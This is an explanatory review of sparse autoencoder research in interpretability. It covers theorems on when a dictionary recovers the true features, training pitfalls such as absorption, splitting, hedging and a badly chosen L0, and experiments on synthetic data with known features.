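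Under these assumptions, Theorem 1 compares the true or "atomic" dictionary with any rival that describes the activations exactly and meets the same isometry condition. Let the rival have m directions and use at most k at a time. It must be identical to the atomic dictionary, apart from order, if any one of the following holds:

- it has the same size and sparsity (m = M and k = K);
- it is sparser (k < K);
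- it is smaller and uses fewer than twice as many directions at a time (m < M and k < 2K).

The second case is impossible, since a rival cannot be identical to the atomic dictionary and also sparser. The third is impossible too, so every smaller dictionary needs at least 2K directions for some activation. For example, suppose activations lie on three rays in a plane, so that M = 3 and K = 1. A dictionary with two directions can match at most two of the rays and must use both directions for the third.

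Peng and colleagues illustrate the intuition with an example about vocabulary. Someone whose window overlooks a tree beside a sidewalk might save space by coining the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would have to combine it with a second new word, "nosidewalk". Separate words for tree and sidewalk are more economical once the two sometimes occur apart.

For almost every choice of A, using a smaller dictionary reduces sparsity by much more than a factor of two. In a space of d dimensions, a dictionary with M′ directions (more than d but fewer than M) needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M of them to represent at least one activation. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary 10% smaller than the atomic one would sometimes need more than 300 directions. However, Theorem 1 does not exclude dictionaries that have more than M directions and are no sparser than the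 atomic one.

Peng and colleagues proved restricted versions of the theorems. AI then proved the final versions, and the proof checker Lean verified them. Whether the postulate describes real networks remains an open question.

### Dictionaries that are too small

Theorem 1 concerns exact descriptions, but SAEs are only approximate and probably have fewer latents than the network has features. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, deals with this case. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of atom i, meaning the share of inputs on which it is present. Let T(m) be the tail mass, the total prevalence of all atoms rarer than the m-th most common one. A dictionary of m directions then recovers atom i whenever

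pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. "Recovers" means that one learned direction is close to the atom's direction and that the corresponding latent, with a suitable threshold, is active on almost the same inputs. The standard of closeness can be arbitrarily strict, but a stricter standard makes C larger.

The proof compares two errors. A dictionary that kept only the m most common atoms would have an error of at most K · T(m). The theorem assumes that the trained dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the best possible, so it is at most a constant times K · T(m). A dictionary that fails to represent atom i has a total error at least proportional to pᵢ, because it makes errors on inputs that contain the atom. If pᵢ is large enough compared with T(m), this error exceeds the limit, so the trained dictionary must represent atom i.

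The theorem also requires that exactly K atoms be present on every input and that the dictionary use the same K. For any two atoms, each must sometimes occur without the other. The strengths of the atoms present must vary over their whole range, without being concentrated at particular values.

The guarantee is numerically weak. Suppose prevalence falls as the inverse square of rank, so that the tenth atom is a hundredth as common as the first. For a dictionary of 10,000 directions, the tail consists of the atoms from rank 10,001 onwards. Their total prevalence is about 1/10,000 of the first atom's, which is how common the atom at rank 100 is. Even if C were as low as 1, the theorem would therefore cover only the first 100 atoms, leaving the other 9,900 directions without a guarantee. In general, if prevalence falls as i^(−α) with α above 1, the number of guaranteed atoms grows as m^(1−1/α).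 Ignoring constants, a dictionary of 10,000 has about 460 guaranteed atoms for α = 3 but only about 5 for α = 1.2. Nobody knows the right α for a language model's features, or whether they follow such a law.

In fact C is far above 1. For K = 2, the proof gives a value of more than 10¹⁹, so in the inverse-square example the theorem does not guarantee the recovery of any atom in a dictionary that could be built. It does show that recovery depends on how common an atom is compared with everything the dictionary leaves out.

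Peng and colleagues found that trained SAEs recovered a much larger share of the common atoms in simulations than the theorem guarantees. They generated the data from up to 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, with exactly eight present at a time. One likely reason for the gap is that the theorem covers every dictionary with a low enough error, including ones that training would never produce.

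Theorem 2 excludes hierarchies, because a child feature such as "mentions a dog" never occurs without its parent, "mentions a pet". Theorem 3 covers a simple hierarchy in which the atoms come in families of one parent and two children. Whenever a family is present, so are its parent and exactly one of its children. A dictionary of m directions then has latents matching all three members of every family whose prevalence is at least a constant times the total prevalence of the families beyond rank m/3. The latents match the members only in when they are active, because the directions are not unique when one feature implies another.

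Surprisingly, this predicts that a broad latent replaced by narrower ones in a larger dictionary should return in a dictionary that is larger still. Peng and colleagues tested this and other predictions on two text-embedding models. The theorem covers only families in which the parent never occurs without a child, but a text can mention a pet without saying what kind it is.

### What training finds

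Knowing that a unique best answer exists is of little use if training doesn't find it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for SAEs and related methods in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They assumed that activations are sums of feature directions and that each feature is so rare that the loss depends almost entirely on inputs with a single active feature. They still found that an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering any of the features.

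A ReLU SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly even when none of its latents matches a feature. Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE has three latents with directions (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Each latent's value is the dot product of the activation with its direction, or 0 if that product is negative. For the activation (1, 0), the values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so the reconstruction is 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1, 0). For (0, 1), the values are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, and the reconstruction is again perfect.

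The example is consistent with the uniqueness theorems because its SAE uses two latents for every single feature. If it could use only one at a time, each latent would have to point along the feature it reconstructs. Shi and colleagues note that theoretical results on superposition often appear to conflict only because they make different assumptions about the decoder, the distribution of the features and the permitted error. Here the difference is how strictly the SAE enforces sparsity. An L1 penalty would also favour the true directions, which give a total of 1 for each activation, compared with 1.4 for the directions in the example.

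A second problem, spurious minima, remains even under strict sparsity. Tang and colleagues give the example of an SAE with the same two features and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. Suppose the first latent takes the value 1 for either feature and has the decoder direction (0.5, 0.5), while the second is never active. The SAE then reconstructs both features as (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of 0.5 each. Two correct latents would have no error, but no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the error. The second latent gets no gradient because it is never active, so gradient descent cannot improve the result.

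Such points are common. Tang and colleagues proved that one exists for every grouping of the features that some encoder can produce, provided at least one group contains several features. At each of these points, every group has a single latent. The proof does not show how often training ends at such a point, and changing the encoder and decoder together may sometimes allow training to leave one. In an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, restarting inactive latents during training led to a lower final loss. This fits the idea that ordinary training had got stuck, but a lower loss is not evidence that the latents match real features.

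Their main remedy, feature anchoring, ties some latents to known directions. With anchoring, a TopK SAE recovered 87.6% of the remaining features in artificial data, up from 84.9%. For real networks, they compute the known directions from labelled examples, so the method is no longer fully unsupervised.

### Obstacles in the design of SAEs

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines an SAE as identifiable if two separate training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes. Such agreement is necessary but not sufficient for recovering a true list of features.

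They identify three properties of ordinary SAEs that stand in the way:

- Latents cannot take negative values, so an SAE often learns two latents with nearly opposite directions for what could be one. Exactly opposite directions are linearly dependent, which violates the spark condition even for K = 1.
- Nothing in training ensures that the learned directions are distinct enough for the codes to be unique.
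- The encoder is too simple, because finding the best sparse code for an activation is a hard problem even when the dictionary is known.

Because of the second property, two SAEs could share every direction and still identify different features in the same text. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, any continuous encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different latents on some inputs.

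They also proved that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionaries and codes if both reconstruct almost perfectly, their latents are active in sufficiently varied combinations, and the restricted isometry property holds for the combinations that occur in the data. Checking the property for only those combinations is much easier than checking it for all possible ones.

Nelson and colleagues then modified the TopK SAE to remove all three obstacles, with mixed results. They measured how much the sets of active latents overlapped between runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the overlap rose from 0.11 for the ordinary SAE to 0.997 for the fully modified one. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, it fell from 0.40 to 0.38, even though the modified SAE reconstructed the activations better. Versions without the more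 powerful encoder raised the overlap on Pythia to between 0.53 and 0.63.

They attribute the full version's poor result to optimisation. That may be right, but real activations may also lack the structure built into the artificial data. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because either would make runs disagree.

### Which assumptions real networks might break

The theorems are relevant to language models only to the extent that their assumptions hold, and researchers have verified none of the main assumptions for the true features of a real network. For example, Peng and colleagues assume that an activation is exactly a sum of atoms, but real SAEs leave a considerable part of the variance unexplained. That part might consist of atoms too rare for the dictionary to include, as the theory would predict, or it might not be a sparse sum at all.

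The isometry condition might fail too. The toy network that stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions breaks it, since equal amounts of two opposite features cancel out in the activation. This shows that training can produce a network that violates the postulate, at least when features are rare enough that cancellation is only occasional. It is unknown whether large language models do the same. Researchers can test the condition on the directions an SAE has learned, but those may not be the directions the network uses.

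The richness assumption is also doubtful. Theorem 1 requires every set of K features to occur together, but some features exclude each other. For example, one token cannot be both the first word of a text and the last word of a long sentence. Theorem 2 requires only that no atom always accompanies another, but even that is hard to check without a list of the atoms. K is also unknown, and in a real network the number of features present probably varies from one token to the next.

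If all the assumptions held, the atoms would be the only efficient sparse description of the activations. But the proofs don't depend on what the atoms mean or on the network's later layers, so an atom might match no human concept, and it might have no effect on the output.

Hillar and Sommer describe an image experiment in which a correct decomposition looked meaningless. Researchers compressed small patches of natural photographs to half their size with a random matrix, then learned a sparse dictionary for the compressed data. The learned directions looked like noise, but when the researchers correlated the codes with the original patches, they found the small striped patterns that sparse coding normally finds in photographs. Without the original patches, they might not have recognised that the decomposition was correct.

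Peng and colleagues are more hopeful about human concepts. They point out that nearly all languages have words for concepts such as "river", "red" and "five", and suggest that the need for short descriptions pushes people and networks towards the same concepts. This could explain why so many latents are easy to label. But speakers of different languages also have similar bodies, needs and surroundings, which could explain the overlap in their words, and language models learn from text written by people who already make these distinctions.

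## Why the training objective can prefer merged, split or partly silent features

Language data and SAE settings often break the assumptions of the uniqueness theorems. For example, the word "short" never occurs without the property "starts with S", and a dictionary may have too few latents. An SAE can then sometimes lower its loss by learning something other than the features that generated the activations. When this happens, longer training doesn't help, because the distorted dictionary has a lower loss than the true one.

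### Composition

In the earlier network with three colours and three shapes, suppose that the six feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and that every activation is the sum of one colour and one shape, each with strength 1. Six latents can reconstruct every activation exactly with two active at a time, but nine latents, one for each combination, can do so with only one active. The nine latents also have a lower L1 penalty. The sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1 has length √2, so a unit-length "blue square" latent needs a value of about 1.41, whereas separate latents for blue and square have values that add up to 2.

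A TopK SAE with k = 2 reaches zero error with either dictionary. But a real activation contains many other features, and an SAE that represents colour and shape with one latent instead of two can use the spare latent to reduce the error elsewhere. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* that this merging can happen even when the network treats the two properties independently.

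Composition needs a large dictionary, because ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 latents when represented separately but 100 when combined. A combined latent also reconstructs its inputs exactly only if the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. If a blue square had strengths of 2 and 1, a combined latent with equal strengths could get no closer than 1.5 and 1.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.5. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires the strengths to vary, so it doesn't cover the example with fixed strengths.

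### Absorption

Composition involves features that occur independently, but an SAE can also activate fewer latents when one feature (the child) never occurs without another (the parent). *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that the SAE can then switch off the parent's latent whenever the child is present.

Let zᵢ and aᵢ be the parent's strength and direction, and zⱼ and aⱼ the child's. For any number c,

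zᵢaᵢ + zⱼaⱼ = (zᵢ + czⱼ)aᵢ + zⱼ(aⱼ − caᵢ)

The left side uses the true directions. The right side gives the same activation using a different dictionary, in which the parent latent has the value zᵢ + czⱼ and the child latent has the direction aⱼ − caᵢ. If c = −1 and both strengths are 1, the parent latent is zero whenever the child feature is present. The child latent's direction is then aᵢ + aⱼ, so it supplies both features at once.

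Suppose that the parent is present on 30% of tokens and the child on 10%, always with the parent, and that their directions are perpendicular and have length 1:

| | Separate latents | With absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent active | 30% of tokens | 20% of tokens |
| Child latent active | 10% of tokens | 10% of tokens |
| Squared error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Average L1 cost, before multiplying by λ | 0.40 | 0.34 |

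The L1 cost falls less than L0 because aᵢ + aⱼ has length √2. When the SAE scales this direction to length 1, the child latent must be 1.41, so the L1 cost is 0.20 + 0.10 × 1.41, or about 0.34. The proof by Chanin and colleagues leaves out this rescaling, so in their version the cost falls to 0.30. Their conclusion still holds with the rescaling included, because the cost keeps falling as c goes from 0 to −1.

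In exchange, the parent latent fails to activate in a third of the cases where the parent feature is present. Someone who labels the latent by reading the texts that activate it most would not notice, because all of those texts contain the parent feature.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause of absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE recovered all of them. When one feature (the child) occurred only together with another (the parent), with its overall frequency unchanged, the SAE absorbed the parent into the child and still recovered the other two. Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. However, that SAE averaged 2 active latents on data that averaged 2.14 active features, so hierarchy may not have been the only cause.

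Peng and colleagues use the same identity to argue that absorption need not happen. With c = −1, the parent latent would have to equal zᵢ − zⱼ, which is negative when the child is stronger than the parent, but latents cannot be negative. If children can be stronger than their parents by any factor, every negative c fails on some input. So c must be at least 0, and the parent latent is then active exactly when the parent feature is present.

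This rules out absorption only if the SAE must reconstruct every activation exactly and the strengths vary widely. In a further toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues kept the child's strength at 1 and let the parent's vary around 1. When both strengths were 1, the child latent had a value of 1.27 and the parent latent 0.22, which fits the identity with c at about −0.78. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75, the parent latent did not activate, even though the child was then stronger than the parent. So whether the reply holds depends on how often children in real networks are much stronger than their parents, which is unknown.

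### The first-letter experiments

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in language models using an undisputed property of words, their first letter. They gave Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, prompts with a few solved examples followed by a word whose first letter it had to name, and recorded its activation at that word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, which classifies an activation using a weighted sum of its numbers. They then took SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for this model, and compared each probe with the most similar latent in each SAE.

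No SAE matched the probes. At low L0 the latents were usually right when active but missed many words, and at high L0 they were active on most of the right words but also on wrong ones.

Latent 6510 in one layer-3 SAE tracked "starts with S" fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on "short", which the probe classified correctly. Latent 1085, which is active on variants of "short", was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as latent 6510's was, but its value on "short" was about five times latent 6510's usual value, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 does on other words.

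An intervention showed that the model used this contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero weakened the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. Zeroing latent 1085 had no significant effect once the probe's direction had been removed from the latent's direction.

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words on which the probe was right but a letter's main latents were all silent. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other latent, pointing at least slightly along the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe gets right. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer active at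 a time. With the same method, Bussmann and colleagues measured a rate of 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an average L0 of 40.

The measure probably understates the problem, because it doesn't count latents that are weaker than they should be or words that several latents absorb together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will answer. Spelling is an extreme case, though. Every word has exactly one first letter, so every latent for a single word falls under a letter. Concepts with looser hierarchies may be less affected.

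### Splitting

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent with several narrower ones, whereas absorption leaves the broad latent in place but stops it firing on some inputs it should cover. In a well-known example of splitting from Bricken and colleagues, a dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, while a dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters in base64 strings, another mainly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text.

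Peng and colleagues explain splitting with a family of three features, "pet", "dog" and "cat". Suppose that every text about a pet mentions either a dog or a cat, equally often, and that all strengths are 1 and all directions perpendicular. The best dictionary then depends on how many latents the family gets:

| Latents for the family | Directions | Active at a time | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
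| 1 | pet + ½ dog + ½ cat | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | pet + dog; pet + cat | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | pet; dog; cat | 2 | 0 |

With one latent, a single unit is active on every text about pets. With two, that unit disappears. A third latent could restore it, but this would double L0 without reducing the error, so using the third latent for something else gives a lower loss. If the strengths of "pet" and "dog" vary separately, however, the combined latents leave an error that a third could remove. This is why Peng and colleagues expect lost parent features to return in very large dictionaries.

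Researchers found a real case in SAEs trained on a text-embedding model. In a dictionary of 512 latents, one latent was active on 96% of inputs that begin with "ab", 88% of those with "ap" and 99% of those with "as". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding latent covered only 24%, 34% and 39%, and each prefix had its own latent. The decline disappeared when the researchers raised the number of latents that could be active in the smaller dictionaries from 32 to 128, the same as in the largest ones. So the decline seems to have come from a tight limit on active latents rather than from dictionary size alone.

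Some splits are harmless. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for tokens that start with a lowercase "l". Both are easy to identify, and together they classified the letter much better than either did alone. Someone studying capitalisation would prefer the split version.

### Hedging

All the examples so far give the SAE enough latents to represent every feature, at least in combination. Real SAEs probably have too few. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a latent may then mix in part of a feature that has no latent of its own.

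Return to the parent on 30% of tokens and the child on 10%, but allow only one latent. If the latent has exactly the parent's direction, it reconstructs the 20% of tokens with the parent alone perfectly and leaves a squared error of 1 on the 10% with both, for an average of 0.10. Now tilt the direction towards the child by an angle θ. If the latent takes its best possible value on each token, the average error is

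0.2 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

For a small tilt, the first term grows with the square of θ while the second falls in proportion to θ, so some tilt always lowers their sum. The sum is lowest at 22.5 degrees, where the average error is about 0.06 and the direction matches neither the parent nor the child.

Hedging requires only correlated features, not a strict hierarchy. In simulations with two features and one latent, Chanin and colleagues found that the latent contained a positive amount of the second feature when the features were positively correlated, and a negative amount when they were negatively correlated. A strong enough L1 penalty prevented the mixing when the positive correlation was weak, because the mixed latent was active too often, but it had no effect on the mixing caused by negative correlation. With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly.

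Hedging is harder to measure in a language model because the true features are unknown. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and compared the old latents with those of a copy trained for equally long without the addition. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that later got its own latent, the old latent should have shifted along the new one's direction. They subtracted the shift along random directions as a control. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the shift was largest in those with 4,096 or fewer, but it never reached zero.

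In one case, the single added latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Hedging would predict this kind of relationship. The test shows that the old directions depended on which other latents were available, but not that the new latents are clean features.

Hedging gets worse in narrow dictionaries and absorption in wide ones, so choosing a different size trades one problem for the other.

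### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few latents are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, with an average of 11 features present in each activation. An SAE with an L0 (average number of active latents per input) of 11 learned all the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct. At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture.

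At the low L0 setting, the trained SAE's mixed latents had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features limited to the same L0. A latent that includes a little of the features that usually occur with its own makes up for latents that the L0 limit keeps silent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also started an SAE at the true features, with an L0 of 1.8 for data with an average of 2 active features, and training moved it away from them. Mixing appeared only between correlated features, including negatively correlated ones. A latent for French poetry might therefore contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two subjects rarely occur together.

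Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0. In this experiment, the true dictionary would have looked worse than the trained one on such a plot at every L0 under 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to choose L0 without knowing the features. Latents that mix the same features have similar directions, so the average similarity between directions should be lowest at the right L0. In the simulation, it was lowest at an L0 of 11. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Latents also predicted human labels best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 under 100, which would be too low.

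The evidence that a very low L0 causes mixing is strong, but the case for 200 is weaker. For one layer of Gemma, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range above the threshold. An L0 of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. The best value also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the simulation, it fell to about 7.6 when the SAE had only 25 latents for the 50 features. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were most accurate at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, with large differences between letters. The method treats similarity as a sign of mixing, so it would also mislead if a network stored related features in similar directions.

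### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address absorption by changing the loss. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without the rest. Leaving out a term that revives inactive latents, the loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the smallest group of latents, x̂₂ a larger group that includes the first, and x̂ₙ the whole dictionary.

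Suppose the parent latent belongs to the smallest group and the child latent only to a larger one. If the parent latent does not fire when the child feature is present, the smallest group can reconstruct neither feature on those tokens, and its squared error there rises from 1 to 2. If the child feature is present on 10% of tokens, this adds 0.10 to the average loss, a penalty that an ordinary SAE does not have.

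Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with five nested groups of latents, ranging in size from 2,048 to 65,536. At an average L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE, and an average of one latent per letter was enough, compared with three. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words and names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was silent on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a "Lily" latent, but its broad latent still activated on the name.

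However, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. It is also subject to hedging, because its smallest group is itself a narrow dictionary. In the example with one latent, hedging would tilt the parent's direction by 22.5 degrees.

In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two effects by giving the smaller groups less weight in the loss. In an artificial hierarchy, a weight of 0.25 for the inner group produced almost perfect latents. On Gemma-2-2B, making each group's weight 0.75 times that of the next larger one improved several benchmark scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs. But no single weight can balance every family of features, because the right weight depends on how often each child feature occurs. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*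 (2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee that separate training runs learn the same useful features.

Nesting also favors broad, common features, which helps if the goal is one latent per letter. But if a network used only narrow variables in some domain, a Matryoshka SAE's training objective would still favor learning a broad one.

### Hidden categories and mixed ones

Composition, splitting and absorption make human categories harder to find but do not remove them. A text mentions something blue whenever any of the three "blue" combinations is active, and a word starts with S whenever latent 6510 or one of the latents that absorbed its cases is active. A researcher with labelled examples can find the right group of latents. This is difficult without labels, because the dictionary does not record which latents belong together, and the main latent for a letter may have very many exceptions.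 Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating a silent latent as a sign that the information is absent.

Hedging and a very low L0 do more damage because they change what individual latents represent. A direction equal to the parent's plus 0.4 times the child's matches neither category. If the child has no latent of its own, there may be no group of latents that isolates it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, make such mismatches measurable by treating both a concept and a latent as sets of inputs. The error is the share of inputs that belong to one set but not the other. A latent for "starts with S" that is silent on "short" has an error relative to the human category, but none relative to the set "starts with S, except short", which the definition also counts as a concept even though people have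 no use for it.

They also proved a limit on what combinations of ReLU latents can select. The activations on which several latents are all active form a convex region, which contains every point between any two of its points. If the activations for dogs lie among those for other pets, no such combination can select every other pet and exclude the dogs. A larger dictionary therefore cannot always separate a child feature's cases from the rest of its parent's.

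A human category can match the network's own variable better or worse than a learned latent does. For "short", the intervention showed that the model relied on the "starts with S" direction, so the human category was a closer match than latent 6510. For base64, the latents may be the closer match. Few people would think to separate encoded text from other encoded data, but the distinction helps a model predict the next characters.

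## Experiments on data whose true features are known

Researchers can check a decomposition against the true features if they generate the activations themselves. They choose a set of feature directions, decide how often and how strongly each feature is present, and add up the directions of the features that are present. They then train an SAE on these activations and compare the directions it learns with the ones they chose. The chosen features are the generating factors by definition. But no network computes anything with these activations, so the experiments can't show whether a method finds the variables a network uses.

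### Measuring recovery

Most comparisons use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each true feature, researchers find the latent with the most similar direction and count the feature as recovered if the similarity is above a threshold. Some similarity arises by chance. In 100 dimensions, a feature's best match among 3,200 random directions has a similarity of about 0.35.

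Shi and colleagues point out that the percentage of features recovered depends on the matching rule. Suppose a "blue square" latent points midway between perpendicular directions for "blue" and "square", so its similarity to each is 0.71. Both features count as recovered at a threshold of 0.7, but neither does at 0.8. A stricter rule pairs each latent with at most one feature, so this latent could count for "blue" or "square" but not both.

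A latent can have the right direction but still be active on the wrong inputs, so researchers also evaluate each latent as a detector of its matching feature. Precision is the share of the latent's activity that occurs when the feature is present, and recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent is active.

### Good reconstruction without recovery

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. The features occurred independently, with strengths around 1, and each activation contained 20 of them on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. This setup rules out several of the causes of distortion described earlier, since there was no hierarchy to cause absorption, no shortage of latents and no mismatch in average sparsity.

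In the first version of the test, all features were equally common. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs reached an explained variance of about 0.67, similar to the at least 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet. Yet they recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its hard limit on the number of active latents for each activation, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. This explanation is plausible, although TopK's limit was fixed while the number of features present varied between activations.

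The second version used more realistic, long-tailed feature frequencies. The most common features were present in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These low percentages matter less for describing a typical activation than for finding a rare feature. In this distribution, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. But half of the features were present in fewer than one activation in 2,000, and TopK missed most of those.

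### Was the test too hard?

Storing n features with k present at once takes a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), by the result of Garg and colleagues described earlier. Here n is 3,200 and k is 20, so k log(n/k) is about 101 with the natural logarithm, and the activations have 100 dimensions. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so 101 is not an exact limit, but the activations have few dimensions to spare.

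A rough calculation shows that an SAE would often choose the wrong latents even if it had all the right directions, because its encoder computes one weighted sum per latent. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, positively or negatively. When 20 features are present at strength 1, their overlaps with the direction of an absent feature add up to a false reading with a typical size of 0.45. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features will then have a reading above 1, the average for a feature that is present.

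Real activations may be less crowded. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a 2,304-dimensional layer of Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values including 160. Nobody knows how many true features the model has or how many are active at once, but if those numbers were n = 73,728 and k = 160, k ln(n/k) would be about 980, less than half the number of dimensions.

Crowding can't be the whole explanation for the failures, because TopK found nearly all the directions in the same data. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, give further evidence that the encoder and the training procedure are at fault. They built 16 datasets in 768 dimensions, with 3,072 to 12,288 features, an average of 60 present at once, and frequencies ranging from equal to strongly long-tailed. With equal frequencies, the average similarity between matched directions for a TopK SAE fell from 0.98 at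 3,072 features to 0.23 at 9,216. For an ordinary ReLU SAE, it was still 0.78 at 9,216 features and fell to 0.37 at 12,288. So TopK, which did clearly better in the other study, failed with fewer features than the older design did.

Their alternative, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning, has no encoder. For each activation, it searches for the latent values that best fit the current dictionary, given an L1 penalty, and then readjusts the values of the active latents without the penalty. It then updates the directions, with an extra term that discourages similar directions from being active together. It recovered nearly all the directions and strengths in all 16 datasets. The data therefore contained the information needed for recovery, and the SAEs failed to extract it.

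Choi and colleagues also kept the dictionary of a trained ReLU SAE fixed and searched for better latent values. On the smallest dataset, this raised the explained variance from 0.66 to 0.89 and the correlation with the true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. The dictionary's directions were therefore already almost right when the explained variance was only about two thirds. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the explained variance was also about two thirds, but almost none of the directions were correct. The datasets differ, but nobody could have distinguished the two cases by the reconstruction score alone.

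Searching for better values didn't help when the dictionary was poor. At 9,216 features, the correlation for the TopK SAE stayed at 0.05. A better encoder has to be used during training, when it can still influence the directions.

### Too many active latents

The earlier experiments in *Sparse but Wrong* showed that an SAE mixes features when too few latents can be active. Allowing too many can be just as harmful. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026), as reported by Lamsiyah and colleagues, placed 128 features in 42 dimensions and trained SAEs with 8,192 latents. Half of the activations contained three features and half contained 20. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when k, the number of active latents, was 20, but 24.2% at k = 30 and 23.4% at k = 50.

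At k = 20, the limit on active latents equals the largest number of features in any activation. At k = 30, every activation has at least ten extra latents, which can lower the error by correcting the mistakes of other latents. Learning a separate, accurate direction for each feature then reduces the error by less.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows the same pattern and also reports the reconstruction loss, which fell as a TopK SAE recovered fewer features. It used activations from a toy model that represented 22 features well. The SAE recovered all 22 at k = 4, about half at k = 6 and 11% at k = 13, while the loss fell from 0.0106 to 0.0003.

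Chen and colleagues suggest controlling how often each latent is active instead of how many are active at once. In their experiments, a latent learned a feature reliably when it was active about as often as the feature was present. The range of frequencies that worked was narrower when there were more features relative to the number of dimensions. Their algorithm divides the latents into groups with different target frequencies and adjusts each latent's offset until the latent is active at roughly its target frequency.

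In the test with 128 features, each feature was present in about 9% of activations. The algorithm recovered all of them when its target frequencies ranged from 0.1% to 50%, but only five (3.9%) when they ranged from 0.1% to 1%. The algorithm still needs an assumption about the data, but a wide range of frequencies is easier to guess than a single correct k.

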